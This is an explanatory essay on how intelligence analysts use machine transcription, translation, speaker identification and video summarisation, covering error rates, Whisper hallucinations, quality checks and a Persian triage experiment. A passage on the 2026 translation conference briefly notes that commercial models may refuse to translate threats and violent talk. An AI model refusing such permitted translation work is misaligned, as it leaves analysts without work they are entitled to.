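# Human judgement in intelligence analysis supported by machine translation, speaker identification and video summarisation

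## What analysts do and where machine processing enters

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into conclusions that a government can use to make decisions. The information may be an intercepted phone call, a satellite image, an agent's report or a newspaper article. Much of it arrives as speech in foreign languages or as long stretches of video, and agencies use software to transcribe and translate the speech, suggest who is speaking and cut the video to a few minutes. Analysts then reason from the software's output. Many of them do not know the original language, and they often have no time to watch the full footage.

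*AI and expertise*, an article the CIA published under a counterintelligence analyst's pen name, Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and interpret what it finds. Software adds a second delegation. For example, a minister may rely on an analyst who has not heard a call, while the analyst relies on a program that has processed it. How far the minister can trust the result depends partly on what the analyst can find out about the program's work.

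### From recording to assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Its *What is Intelligence?* lists five steps in producing intelligence: direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. The fourth step in the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* is "Analysis & Production". In practice, the work is less orderly than either list and often returns to earlier steps. Neither list includes triage as a separate step, although triage, which means deciding what material deserves further work and what to set aside, determines what reaches the later steps.

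In an invented example, an agency intercepts a four-minute phone call between two men who speak a regional dialect. One program transcribes the call and another translates the transcript into English. One line of the translation reads, "The delivery goes to the workshop on Thursday." A speaker identification system compares the caller's voice with the agency's existing recordings and proposes a match to a known man of interest to the agency. That Thursday, a camera records twelve hours of video of a building. Summarisation software cuts the video to six minutes, in which a van pulls up and two people carry boxes inside.

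The material has now gone through collection and processing. Triage comes next, unless it has already happened during those steps. It selects this call and these six minutes of footage, out of all that week's calls and footage, for a person to examine. An analyst considers them alongside whatever else the agency knows and writes an assessment, a finished product that states conclusions for a decision-maker.

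The analyst wants to conclude that the known speaker arranged a delivery to that building and that the delivery took place on Thursday. This conclusion depends on several claims. The caller must be the known speaker, and the translation of what he said must be accurate. "The workshop" must be the building in front of the camera. The boxes must be the delivery, and the rest of the twelve hours must contain nothing that would change the conclusion.

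ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires American analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. A machine translation does not fit neatly into either category, because each word is the result of a choice among alternatives even though the text looks like information. A proposed speaker match is already a claim about who was on the telephone. Analysts receive both before the stage that the intelligence cycle calls analysis, so the usual division between processing and analysis obscures some of these choices and claims.

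### Language analysts and all-source analysts

Two kinds of analyst might handle the call, and they differ greatly in how well they can check the software's output. A language analyst understands the language spoken and can check a translation against the original. On its 2008 recruitment page *Language Analysis*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, told applicants that they would work directly with the original speech or text and be the first to determine its relevance. A 2026 NSA vacancy notice still describes the job as analysing, transcribing and translating key information for policymakers and military leaders.

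An all-source analyst combines many kinds of reporting, often without knowing the original language. In its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023), the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the UK office that sets standards for this work, uses "all-source" to mean using all available information, secret and non-secret. PHIA compares the work to a jigsaw, in which analysis finds the pieces and fits them together, while assessment gives an understanding of the whole picture even when pieces are missing.

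In the invented case, a language analyst could play the recording and hear whether the caller said "workshop". The all-source analyst, who writes the conclusion, has only the English sentence. PHIA expects even analysts at its most junior skill level to set out the main strengths and weaknesses of their sources and to keep an audit trail of the argument. An analyst can hardly do that for a line of translation without knowing that a machine produced it and how well the machine translates the dialect.

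Analysts then have to express two kinds of uncertainty in the finished assessment. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines probability as how likely a statement is to be true, and analytical confidence as how sound and stable the basis for that judgement is. British analysts state probability in fixed terms, with "likely" meaning roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "unlikely" roughly 25 to 35. The American bands in ODNI's standards are wider, at 55 to 80 and 20 to 45. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the information base, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and volatile the subject is.

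Suppose the analyst judges it likely that the known speaker arranged the delivery. If a dialect speaker has listened to the call, a specialist has compared the voices and an independent source agrees, the analyst may hold that judgement with high confidence. If the judgement rests on three machine outputs that nobody has checked, confidence should be low, even though the analyst still says "likely". One hour with a dialect speaker might change that judgement a lot in either direction. Readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence. A paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions showed this confusion when an assessment put both in one sentence, and ODNI forbids American analysts to combine them in that way.

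### Why agencies automate

Most of the difficulty arises because agencies collect far more calls than their language analysts can listen to. *Babel Overview* (2011), from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, describes the typical problem, in which agencies acquire thousands of hours of speech in a language that has suddenly become important, few analysts understand it, and no speech technology exists for it. For illustration, an analyst who listens for six hours a day, 220 days a year, gets through 1,320 hours a year. Hearing 5,000 hours once, without writing anything down, would take that person nearly four years.

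Agencies also cannot solve the problem simply by hiring more analysts. Britain has a little over 1,700 intelligence analysts across all government departments, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, and PHIA's framework does not require them to know most of the world's languages. In the United States, The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that an NSA programme automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on a fraction. The Cipher Brief's figures are trade commentary rather than an official count, but their scale explains the appeal of automation.

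Agencies routinely selected what to examine long before the current software existed. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, summarise an official account of how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, intercepted communications in bulk in 2016. GCHQ first chose communications links that seemed likely to carry something of value. It filtered the traffic on those links and ran queries against what was left, and analysts then used their experience to decide which results to open. The oversight body for these powers was confident that analysts never review most of what bulk collection gathers. The practical alternative to machine triage is therefore usually a cruder filter or no reading at all, rather than a careful human reading of everything.

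### The RUSI study and augmented intelligence

GCHQ commissioned the study by Babuta and colleagues from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The study gives a good overview of where machine processing enters analysis. Babuta and colleagues use "augmented intelligence" to mean software that supports analysts but leaves the judgement to them, and they divide it into three kinds.

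The first is the automation of sensory processing: hearing, reading and watching. Babuta and colleagues include speech-to-text transcription, which they thought could dramatically cut the labour of processing intercepted audio, and machine translation, which can work on transcribed text or directly on sound. Speaker identification would let analysts search large stores of voice recordings. Video summarisation would pick out key frames that capture a longer film's content, or detect a change over time and show it to the analyst. Their military example is a summarisation system that the Software Engineering Institute in the United States was developing to alert operators to significant events, such as someone planting a roadside bomb.

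The second kind is filtering and triage of bulk data, in which software flags items and a person examines them. The third is behavioural analytics, which uses data about individuals to draw conclusions about them or forecast what they will do. Terrorist violence is rare, so there are few past cases to build a statistical model from, and those cases show no consistent profile of an offender. Babuta and colleagues were much less favourable to this kind, concluding that predicting individual behaviour was neither feasible nor desirable and that agencies would do better with systems that gather relevant information and flag it for review.

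Babuta and colleagues found that none of the uses they identified could replace human judgement. This finding deserves some weight but also some care, because they drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people in the national security community and did not test the tools. They also omitted or sanitised some material after consulting their project partners. They argue against prediction in detail, but their passage on transcription, translation and speaker identification describes labour savings without giving error rates. A year earlier, a committee of the US National Academies had also relied on expert opinion in reaching a similar view in *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), on the ground that people can exercise judgement under high uncertainty and risk.

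The study also predates current language models. Its example of rapid recent progress is OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019. The CIA has since produced a report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Any part of the study's finding that depended on the tools being clumsy is now dated, but the part about responsibility is much less so, because someone must still answer for the conclusion even when the translation is better.

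Babuta and colleagues recommend that an analyst treat the output of an AI system as another source of information, to weigh alongside professional judgement. This advice is sensible and easy for a language analyst to follow, but it is harder for the all-source analyst in the invented case. Using professional judgement, she may conclude that the translated sentence fits what she knows of the known speaker, but cannot determine whether the caller said it.

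The same difficulty affects the phrase "human in the loop", which officials and suppliers often offer as a safeguard. It means that a person must act before a machine output takes effect, but that person may be unable to detect an error. An analyst who must approve a translation from a dialect she does not speak is in the loop, but her approval does not make the translation more accurate. Babuta and colleagues warn that operators may defer to the software at the expense of their own judgement, which would make the decision automated in practice, whatever its official description.

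### Deciding where to look and supporting a conclusion

An agency can use the same machine output to decide what to look at or to support a conclusion in an assessment. Much confusion about whether these tools are "good enough" comes from not specifying which use is meant.

Agencies' own documents mostly describe the first use. An NSA staff newsletter, which The Intercept published from the Snowden archive, presents machine translation as a way to tell whether a text holds information that a language analyst should translate carefully. It presents speaker search as a way to tell whether the speaker is someone who has provided good information in the past. IARPA (2021) likewise described its programme for searching foreign-language speech and text as an approach to "data discovery". In each case, a person who understands the material is supposed to examine it afterwards.

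The same software output can be excellent for triage but unreliable as a statement of fact. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 calls matter, and that software flags 500 calls, including 90 of those 100. Language analysts who use the flags for triage listen to a twentieth of the material and find nine-tenths of what they need, though they spend some tedious hours on the 410 false alarms. If an all-source analyst instead writes a flag into an assessment as a fact about a call, with no one having listened to it, the statement will be false more than four times in five on these figures. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second no one has listened to the calls to remove its mistakes.

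The errors also differ in how they come to light. A sceptical colleague who reads a false statement in an assessment can ask for a source check and go back to the recording. But nobody has the job of listening to the other 9,500 calls, so the agency does not learn that the software passed over ten it needed unless events reveal it. An article on the RUSI study in about:intel, an online discussion site, singles out the danger that a system may screen out relevant information because it is statistically insignificant. However, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a report on how to present machine-derived findings to decision-makers, points out that an agency which declines to use AI also risks missing patterns, and so falls short of the comprehensive coverage that British standards ask for. A filter that finds 90 of the 100 calls is a clear gain over one that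 would have found 40, and the ten it misses are no reason to return to the weaker filter.

Material produced for one purpose gets used for others. A rough translation made to show whether a call is worth an hour of a language analyst's time is also readable English, and an all-source analyst with a deadline can paste it into a draft. In the invented case, the proposed speaker match may have served its proper purpose by bringing the call to someone's attention, but naming the known speaker as the caller in the assessment puts the match to a different use.

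The video raises a less obvious version of the problem. The six-minute summary is meant to show the analyst where to look, and she can check it against the corresponding part of the original. But suppose she also writes in her assessment that only one vehicle came to the building that day. She has inferred this from what the software left out, and the evidence for it is in the eleven hours and fifty-four minutes of footage that nobody has watched.

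## How speech transcription and machine translation produce errors

In the invented case, a translation model works from a speech recogniser's transcript, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. The translation model receives only the words the recogniser selected, not the audio.

If a caller said the dialect word for "orchard" and the recogniser transcribed it as the word for "workshop", the translation model would correctly translate the wrong word. Comparing the English with the transcript would not reveal the mistake, because the transcript itself doesn't match the recording. The transcript also loses tone, emphasis and hesitation, so a sarcastic "of course" looks the same as a sincere one.

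Some newer systems translate speech directly into text in another language. They have no separate transcript that can pass early mistakes on to the translation, and they can in principle use the speaker's tone. However, an agency's checker may have no intermediate text to compare with the recording. Direct systems have not displaced cascades, which transcribe speech before translating it. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (Macháček, Züfle and Klejch, 2026) reports that cascades that use a large language model as the translator tend to perform best, though they can be large and costly, while direct systems tend to be small and still perform well.

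Macháček and colleagues also traced where errors begin. They had native speakers of Czech, German and Hebrew mark the errors in machine translations of recorded speech, then checked whether the matching words in the transcript were correct. The errors divided almost evenly between speech processing and translation alone. The sample was only 32 minutes of audio, from a debate and a conference talk, so the even split may not hold for telephone calls. The result does suggest that an agency that buys a better recogniser but keeps its old translation model will still have many errors.

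### How a model writes a sentence

A neural translation model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If x is the source text and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the translation, the model gives a whole translation this probability:

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

A machine translation model can calculate the probability of a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the source text and the tokens already generated. Many speech recognisers work in the same way, with audio in place of the source text.

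The source and the sentence so far both influence each word the model chooses. When the source is clear, they usually favour the same word. When it is faint, ambiguous or unlike the training data, the probabilities of the possible next words must still add up to one, and the sentence so far has more influence. For example, after "The delivery goes to the", a model might give "workshop" a probability of 0.40, "shop" 0.35 and "orchard" 0.05. It outputs "workshop", and the analyst cannot see that "shop" was almost as probable. The model then chooses the following words as though "workshop" were certain.

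Machine translation can read well even when it is wrong. An analyst can judge its fluency, or how natural the English sounds, by reading it, but nobody can judge its faithfulness, or whether the English means what the speaker meant, without the original. A human translator who misses a word can write "unclear", but a model writes a plausible word instead unless its developers have trained it to mark gaps.

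The translation model's probabilities only partly help to identify errors, because they measure how well a word fits the source as the model received it. In a cascade, the translation model has no access to the recording, so it can give a high probability to a misheard word that makes a natural sentence.

### What word error rate counts

Researchers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with a reference transcript that a person has made, and count the changes needed to turn one into the other:

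word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

The formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose the caller in the invented case said, translated word for word into English: "Listen the delivery not goes to the workshop on Thursday tell your cousin and I will call him tomorrow evening." A recogniser that misses only "not" makes one deletion in 20 words, so its word error rate is 1/20, or 5 per cent. The translation model then produces exactly the line that the analyst has in front of her, which means the opposite of what the caller said.

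Another recogniser might keep "not" but drop "listen", "will" and both uses of "the", and write "cousins" for "cousin" and "eve" for "evening". These four deletions and two substitutions give an error rate of 30 per cent, six times that of the first recogniser. But the message is still intact, so the second transcript of this sentence is more useful to the analyst.

A low error rate over many hours of speech is useful because fewer errors overall generally means fewer disastrous ones, but it does not show that a particular sentence is correct. The rate also depends on spelling conventions, which is a problem for dialects that people seldom write down. In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) report that their recogniser beat its strongest rival by 1.82 percentage points on Arabic speech, but by only 0.74 points on clips unaffected by the rival's fixed conventions for numbers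 and script.

### What makes intercepted speech hard

Arabic shows how much dialect affects transcription errors. Most recognisers are trained mainly on Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in writing and formal broadcasts, while people on the telephone speak their own dialect. *Arab Voices* (2026) compares 14 models on the standard language and a range of dialects. Nine of the models generate text token by token, as described above, and the other five match text to slices of sound without using their earlier output. The table gives word error rates in per cent for the standard language and five of the dialects.

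| Variety | Lowest of all 14 models | Highest of the five non-generating models | Highest of the nine generating models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 10.19 | 38.94 | 18.51 |
| Kuwaiti | 19.45 | 86.47 | 39.59 |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | 28.77 | 72.61 | 125.22 |
| Sanaani (Yemen) | 34.63 | 74.99 | 188.30 |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 71.16 | 94.02 | 271.25 |
| North Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 75.45 | 94.65 | 367.74 |

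The lowest error rate on Iraqi speech is about seven times the lowest on Modern Standard Arabic. An agency that chose the recogniser with the lowest error rate on Modern Standard Arabic would not have had the best one for any of these five dialects.

Error rates can exceed 100 per cent because the formula counts inserted words. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words in the reference, so anything over 100 must come from insertions. At 367.74 per cent, the model inserted at least two and a half words for every word spoken. In these rows only the generating models passed 100 per cent, which fits the explanation that such models continue from their own output when they can get little guidance from the sound. Yet generating models also had the lowest rate in every row, so the same design can produce both the best and the worst transcriptions of dialect.

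Error rates differ between tests. *Almieyar* (2026) tested speech recognisers on dialect speakers' descriptions of pictures, collected through the messaging service Telegram. OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had the lowest overall word error rate, 34.9 per cent, while Whisper-large-v3, an openly available OpenAI recogniser, had 49.5 per cent. Some of the weaker systems got most letters right but many words wrong, mainly because they dropped or changed weak letters and short grammatical elements. Several Arabic dialects mark negation with such elements, so the missing "not" in the example above could realistically occur.

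Khaled and colleagues report much lower error rates. On 120 hours of Modern Standard Arabic and eight dialects, their system averaged 15.52 per cent, with 24.96 per cent on Lebanese. They were testing their own product, as they work for EchoNova, which uses the recogniser in a voice agent for Arabic customer service. However, they compared it with eleven other systems and reported the Lebanese result even though a rival system did better on it. Better recognisers probably explain part of the difference from the other tests, but the tests also used different speakers, recordings and dialects. A single error rate for "Arabic" would be of little use to an agency, which needs a rate for the dialect and telephone line in question, measured on its own recordings.

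Intercepted calls in dialect usually have other problems too, such as noise, a poor line, slang or code words. When noise or a poor line makes the words harder to hear, a generative model relies more on what people usually say. It is then more likely to replace slang and code words, which often use an ordinary word in an unexpected place, with words it expects. A code word can also mislead when it is transcribed and translated correctly, because a faithful translation of "the delivery" won't show that it means a person.

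Names cause errors in both transcription and translation. A recogniser may write an unfamiliar surname as a common word that sounds similar, and a translation model may translate a name that is also a word, such as the Arabic name Amal, which means "hope". When speakers switch languages in mid-sentence, a recogniser may fit the sounds of one language to the vocabulary of another. People who know each other leave a great deal unsaid, and many languages allow a speaker to omit "he" or "they". The translation model then has to supply an English subject without the background the speakers share. Developers have little material for training a model to handle any of this in a dialect with few recordings and hardly any translated text.

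### Text from silence

A recogniser can also write sentences when nobody has spoken. This is called hallucination, meaning fluent output with no basis in the original, and Whisper is the best-known case. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites the 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that drew attention to the problem. The study reported that about 1 per cent of Whisper transcripts contained unsupported content, and that roughly 38 per cent of those included potentially harmful or misleading statements. Hallucination was more common in recordings with long pauses or little speech.

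Researchers have since isolated the problem of invented text by giving Whisper recordings that contain no speech. Word error rate cannot be calculated for these recordings because it divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) therefore measures the share of clips for which the model produces any text. The largest count comes from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), in which Whisper invented text in 121,378 of 301,317 runs, or 40.3 per cent. About 9 per cent of these inventions repeated the same text in a loop.

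The 1 per cent figure applies to recordings of people talking and the 40 per cent figure to noise and silence, so the second does not replace the first. An intercepted call lies somewhere between the two. If one speaker puts the telephone down to look for something, the call may contain a long stretch of noise or silence, where errors are more likely.

The same clip produced different invented text when the researchers cut it to different lengths, so the sound alone did not determine the output. According to the 2026 study, this suggests that step-by-step generation plays a part. Just 1,270 phrases accounted for about two-thirds of the inventions, and an agency could flag those phrases automatically. A person would still need to check the flagged phrases, because people do say them. Many of the inventions are fillers or acknowledgements, which seem harmless, but an invented "okay" after a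 proposal can read as consent.

Software that detects speech and removes silence before transcription would prevent some of these errors. It would also remove some faint speech, which may be the important part of an intercept.

### Translation tests in 2025 and 2026

The most thorough public test of translation takes place every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems on source texts chosen because an automatic estimator rated them as difficult. People judged the translations for about half of the 30 language pairs. For most of those pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100, where 33 meant flawed and 66 good.

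The speech part of the test used clips of 30 to 50 seconds from online videos. The organisers transcribed them with Whisper-large-v3 and switched to an older version when its output contained made-up text or lacked punctuation. Competing teams received the uncorrected transcripts and the original recordings. The judges watched the video, so they scored each translation against what the speaker said.

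Speech was the hardest material to translate overall. In 10 of the 14 language pairs with scores on this scale, the best system did worse on speech than on any other kind of material. The best English-to-Estonian system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech, and the best English-to-Russian system scored 94.8 and 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues think speech recognition errors are the likely reason. Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with scores of 80.8 on speech and 74.7 on news. The best system for Maasai, a language of Kenya with little training data, averaged 11.5.

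These results justify fair confidence in machine translation between widely used languages. Professional human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so judges often rated the best machine translations as equal or better. But the evidence applies only partly to intelligence work. All the translations that people judged were from English, Czech or Japanese, and none were into English. Agencies in English-speaking countries mostly need translation into English, where the difficulty is understanding a dialect rather than writing it. People who make videos also speak so that strangers can understand them, which people on a private call do not need to do.

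WMT has held another round since the 2025 scores, which therefore describe an earlier set of systems. *WMT26*, Machine Translate's programme of the 2026 conference, lists new findings on translation and automatic quality checks. It also lists a test set for refusals, over-generation and hallucination in language models that translate. Refusals would be a particular problem for an intelligence agency, whose material includes threats and talk of violence that a commercial model may refuse to translate.

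### Can software find the mistakes?

Automatic quality estimation systems are designed to assess a translation without comparing it with a human one. They use the source text and the output to predict the score a person would give, or which words a person would mark as wrong. An analyst who cannot read the original would want both the score and the marked words.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested software that evaluates translations, using the WMT25 translations. They scored how well the software marked errors with F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of the software-marked text that a human judge also marked, and recall (R) is the share of the human-marked text that the software also marked. A mark in the right place with the wrong severity received half credit.

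The best system, GemSpanEval, averaged an F1 of 13.47 per cent across the language pairs, compared with 47.48 per cent for a second human judge scored against the first in the same way. GemSpanEval's average recall was 10.87 per cent, so it missed nearly nine-tenths of the text that the human judge had marked. The version tested could also use a human reference translation where one existed, which an analyst with a new intercept does not have.

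Judges disagree about where an error starts and ends, and about whether a clumsy phrase counts as an error, which helps explain the low human figure. For English to Japanese, the second judge scored only 12.04 per cent, so a low machine score there is weak evidence about the machine's ability. For English to Egyptian Arabic, however, the second judge scored 77.96 per cent and GemSpanEval 20.60, a gap too large for disagreement between people to explain.

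Errors that change the conclusion matter more to an intelligence analyst than clumsy phrases, but the averages above combine the two. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that automatic marks agreed with human marks better on major errors than on minor ones, which is somewhat encouraging. Lavie and colleagues also looked separately at catastrophic translations, those with a human score below 10. For Egyptian Arabic, where systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic by mistake, the best automatic checks reached an F1 of 84 per cent, against 98 for the second judge. However, a baseline that used only the source text scored 76 per cent, because bad translations were so common in this set that flagging nearly everything worked quite well. For Russian, where catastrophic translations were rarer, no automatic check exceeded 16 per cent, and the second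 judge scored 13.

In quality estimation, language models were good at telling which of two translation systems was better over a whole test, but weaker at judging individual passages. An agency can therefore use them to help choose software, but has much less reason to trust a high score for a single line of a call. Fluent text that had nothing to do with the source also scored highly on some checks, although this is the kind of error the analyst hoped they would catch.

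A checker that reads only the transcript can miss errors made in transcription. If the transcription drops a "not" and produces "The delivery goes to the workshop", a translation with the same meaning will look perfect. Macháček and colleagues tested checkers with and without access to the audio. The text-only checker was better at catching pure translation errors, while a model that could process audio was better at catching errors from speech processing. Both performed well below people. From English to Czech, the text-only checker reached an F1 of 38.7 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for a human annotator who repeated the task a month later. From English to Hebrew, it marked almost nothing and scored 1.8 per cent.

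A marked word is therefore worth checking against the source, but the absence of marks does not mean that a line has been checked. The marks are more useful to a language analyst, who can confirm or dismiss each one. In earlier research reviewed in the 2026 annotation study, people who revised automatic marks caught errors they would otherwise have missed, and took up to 12 per cent less time than people who started from scratch.

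### The AP's report on Arabic-to-Hebrew translation

There is little public evidence that translation errors have affected real operations. The most direct account is in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

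The Israeli military told the AP that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. It also said that its analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, then examine the targets independently with high-ranking officers, and that the tools make the intelligence process more accurate. It declined to answer detailed written questions about its use of American commercial AI products. Mednick and colleagues report that when intercepted calls are attached to a person's profile, the time of each call and the names and numbers of those on it are immediately visible, but listening to the original audio or seeing a translated transcript takes an extra step.

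The officer's statement and the military's could both be true. Even if a rule requires an Arabic speaker to check every translation, some translations may go unchecked, or a checker under pressure may miss an error. The investigation also drew on internal company data showing heavy use of transcription and translation tools after October 2023. Those data support the claim that the military relied on such tools but do not confirm the mistakes.

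If the officer is truthful and understood what he saw, wrong machine translations contributed to more than one targeting mistake. One unnamed witness cannot show how often this happened, or whether human translators working at the same speed would have made fewer mistakes. It is also unclear from the published account which software produced the translations, whether the fault began in the transcript, and whether anyone carried out the required check. The AP mentions Whisper's tendency to invent text, but it does not connect Whisper to these mistakes. To settle the matter, the military would have to sample past targets and have Arabic speakers compare the recordings with the Hebrew that the officers read.

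## What analysts can safely do with a translation they cannot check

An analyst who cannot tell whether a translation is right may still be able to tell whether the original is worth a language analyst's time. This is easier to judge because a comment about Hezbollah will usually mention Hezbollah even in a translation that garbles the writer's opinion of it. In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) tested how well working intelligence analysts do this kind of triage using machine translation (MT). They knew of no earlier study of such triage in intelligence analysis.

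### The Persian triage experiment

Twenty-six analysts from a US intelligence agency completed the experiment. All had at least three months' experience using machine translation to sort foreign-language material, and they knew little or no Persian. Martindale and Carpuat could not use real intelligence material for security reasons, so they used 61 comments that readers had posted on Persian-language news sites. Two of the four tasks were about the war in Ukraine, and the other two were about Hezbollah and ISIS.

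For each comment, the analyst chose "Relevant" or "Nothing to Report". If she chose "Relevant", she also marked which entity the comment was about, such as Russia or Ukraine, and whether the writer's opinion was positive, negative or unclear. These answers gave three measures of accuracy: relevance, entity and sentiment. Judging sentiment takes the most understanding, since an analyst can often identify the entity just by spotting a name.

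Twelve analysts saw one neural translation of each comment and fourteen saw two. Every analyst also had a rule-based translation for half of the tasks. The first neural system was NLLB-200, a freely available model that covers 200 languages. The second was SYSTRAN, a commercial product familiar to US government users. Martindale and Carpuat wanted neural systems with substantially different training data so they would be unlikely to invent the same text.

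The rule-based system, Motrans, was developed from electronic dictionaries. It prints alternatives where a word is ambiguous, such as "who/when", and it translated one badly spaced slogan as "long live+Hizbollah". Its output is awkward to read, but each word or phrase corresponds to specific words in the Persian. Motrans can therefore mistranslate a word but cannot invent or drop a passage as a neural system can.

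Two Persian language analysts did the same task from the original text and settled on an answer key. Their initial judgements of relevance agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so some comments were evidently hard to classify even for people who could read them. They also rated the translations of all 556 comments from which Martindale and Carpuat chose the 61. About 49 per cent of NLLB-200's translations, 41 per cent of SYSTRAN's and 49 per cent of Motrans's failed to convey the gist.

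With NLLB-200 alone, the analysts' average scores ranged from 70.5 per cent for sentiment to nearly 80 per cent for entities. Sentiment accuracy was 72.5 per cent when the translation conveyed the gist and 67.7 per cent when it did not. This small difference suggests that the analysts relied heavily on context and general knowledge. For example, all six opinions about ISIS in the answer key were negative, which an analyst could have guessed without a translation.

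### What the extra translations added

Martindale and Carpuat report the effect of each extra translation as an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a correct answer. The table applies the study's odds ratios to their hypothetical analyst, who makes three correct relevance judgements for every wrong one (odds of 3:1) when given one neural translation.

| Translations shown | Odds of a correct relevance judgement | Share correct |
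|---|---|---|
| One neural | 3:1 | 75% |
| One neural and one rule-based | 4.5:1 | 82% |
| Two neural | 6.8:1 | 87% |
| Two neural and one rule-based | 5.3:1 | 84% |

The odds ratio was 2.26 for a second neural translation (confidence interval 1.37 to 3.74) and 1.52 for the rule-based translation (1.02 to 2.26, which only just excludes no effect). If the two benefits had been independent, the odds with all three translations would have been about 10:1. A negative interaction, with an odds ratio of 0.52, reduced them to 5.3:1. The benefits therefore overlapped, and a third version may also have given the analysts more text to reconcile. On this evidence, an agency that already shows two neural translations has little reason to add a rule-based one for relevance judgements.

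The rule-based translation was more useful for identifying entities. It multiplied the odds of a right or partly right answer by 1.74, while the second neural translation had no significant effect. Six analysts said they used the rule-based system, Motrans, to spot keywords. One took the literal translation of a word and "plugged [it] into the right spot of the neural translations".

Neither addition significantly improved sentiment accuracy. Both estimates were favourable, at 1.58 for the second neural translation and 1.29 for Motrans, so a larger study might find a modest benefit. The published table contains an error, because the interval it gives for the second neural translation, 0.43 to 1.49, does not include the estimate.

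A second neural translation also made the analysts more confident, nearly tripling the odds of a higher confidence rating. Their confidence still tracked accuracy, as higher confidence went with about 3.2 times the odds of a correct judgement on relevance and 3.7 times the odds on sentiment. The added confidence would have been dangerous if they had become equally confident about right and wrong answers.

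The experiment showed that analysts were right more often when they felt surer. Martindale and Carpuat call this confidence well calibrated, which slightly overstates the result. Calibration means that people who say they are 90 per cent sure are right nine times in ten, and the analysts could have been too sure throughout and still been right more often when they felt surer. An analyst with two translations may also feel surer about a writer's opinion, even though the second translation brought no reliable gain there.

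The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The comparison between one and two neural translations rests on groups of 12 and 14 people. Martindale and Carpuat also chose threads in which NLLB-200's translation was misleading and another system did better, with at least two such comments per task for SYSTRAN and two for Motrans. That was a sensible way to test whether analysts can use a better translation when they have one, but the gain in ordinary traffic is probably smaller.

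The material differed from much intelligence work too. Most participants found the tasks similar to or harder than their usual triage, though two pointed out that they normally sort whole documents. Comparing two versions of a long document takes more effort than comparing two versions of a comment. The experiment also used written text, so it did not test errors in transcribing speech. Martindale and Carpuat produced the translations before large language models were available, and a better first translation would leave less for a second one to correct.

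### When agreement between translations means something

Comparing two fluent translations of the same passage can reveal a problem that an analyst would miss in either one alone. If the delivery is going to the workshop in one version but not in the other, at least one version is wrong. The analyst cannot tell which, but she can ask a language analyst to check that point.

Agreement between systems is also informative if they make different mistakes. Suppose two systems each mistranslate 200 of 1,000 lines, their errors are independent, and two wrong translations of a line have the same meaning one time in ten. Both systems will be right on 640 lines and both wrong on 40, including 4 on which they agree. The analyst will see agreement on 644 lines, of which only 4 will be wrong.

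Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 lines cause both systems to make the same error, while each still gets 200 lines wrong in total. The two will agree on about 812 lines, of which about 101, or one in eight, will be wrong. A line on which they agree is then only modestly more reliable than a single translation, which is wrong one time in five.

The invented phone call is closer to this second situation. If the recogniser dropped "not" from the transcript that both translation models use, both translations will have the delivery going to the workshop. The agency would need a second recogniser, or a person listening to the call, to find the mistake. Two systems may also share an error because neither has learned the dialect word, or because both translate a code word literally.

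Martindale and Carpuat suggest that future studies could use one large language model to produce several translations. This would take few resources and might show where the model's output is uncertain. But all the versions would reflect the same training data, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between models that different developers had trained on different data.

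### How well readers notice errors unaided

Readers who have no second version to compare judge a translation mostly by how it reads. Martindale's wider research, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, found that people who did not know the source language believed a translation mostly because it was fluent, and partly because it was plausible. Plausibility is a risky guide for an intelligence analyst, because a mistranslation that matches her expectations will seem more believable than an accurate translation that contradicts them.

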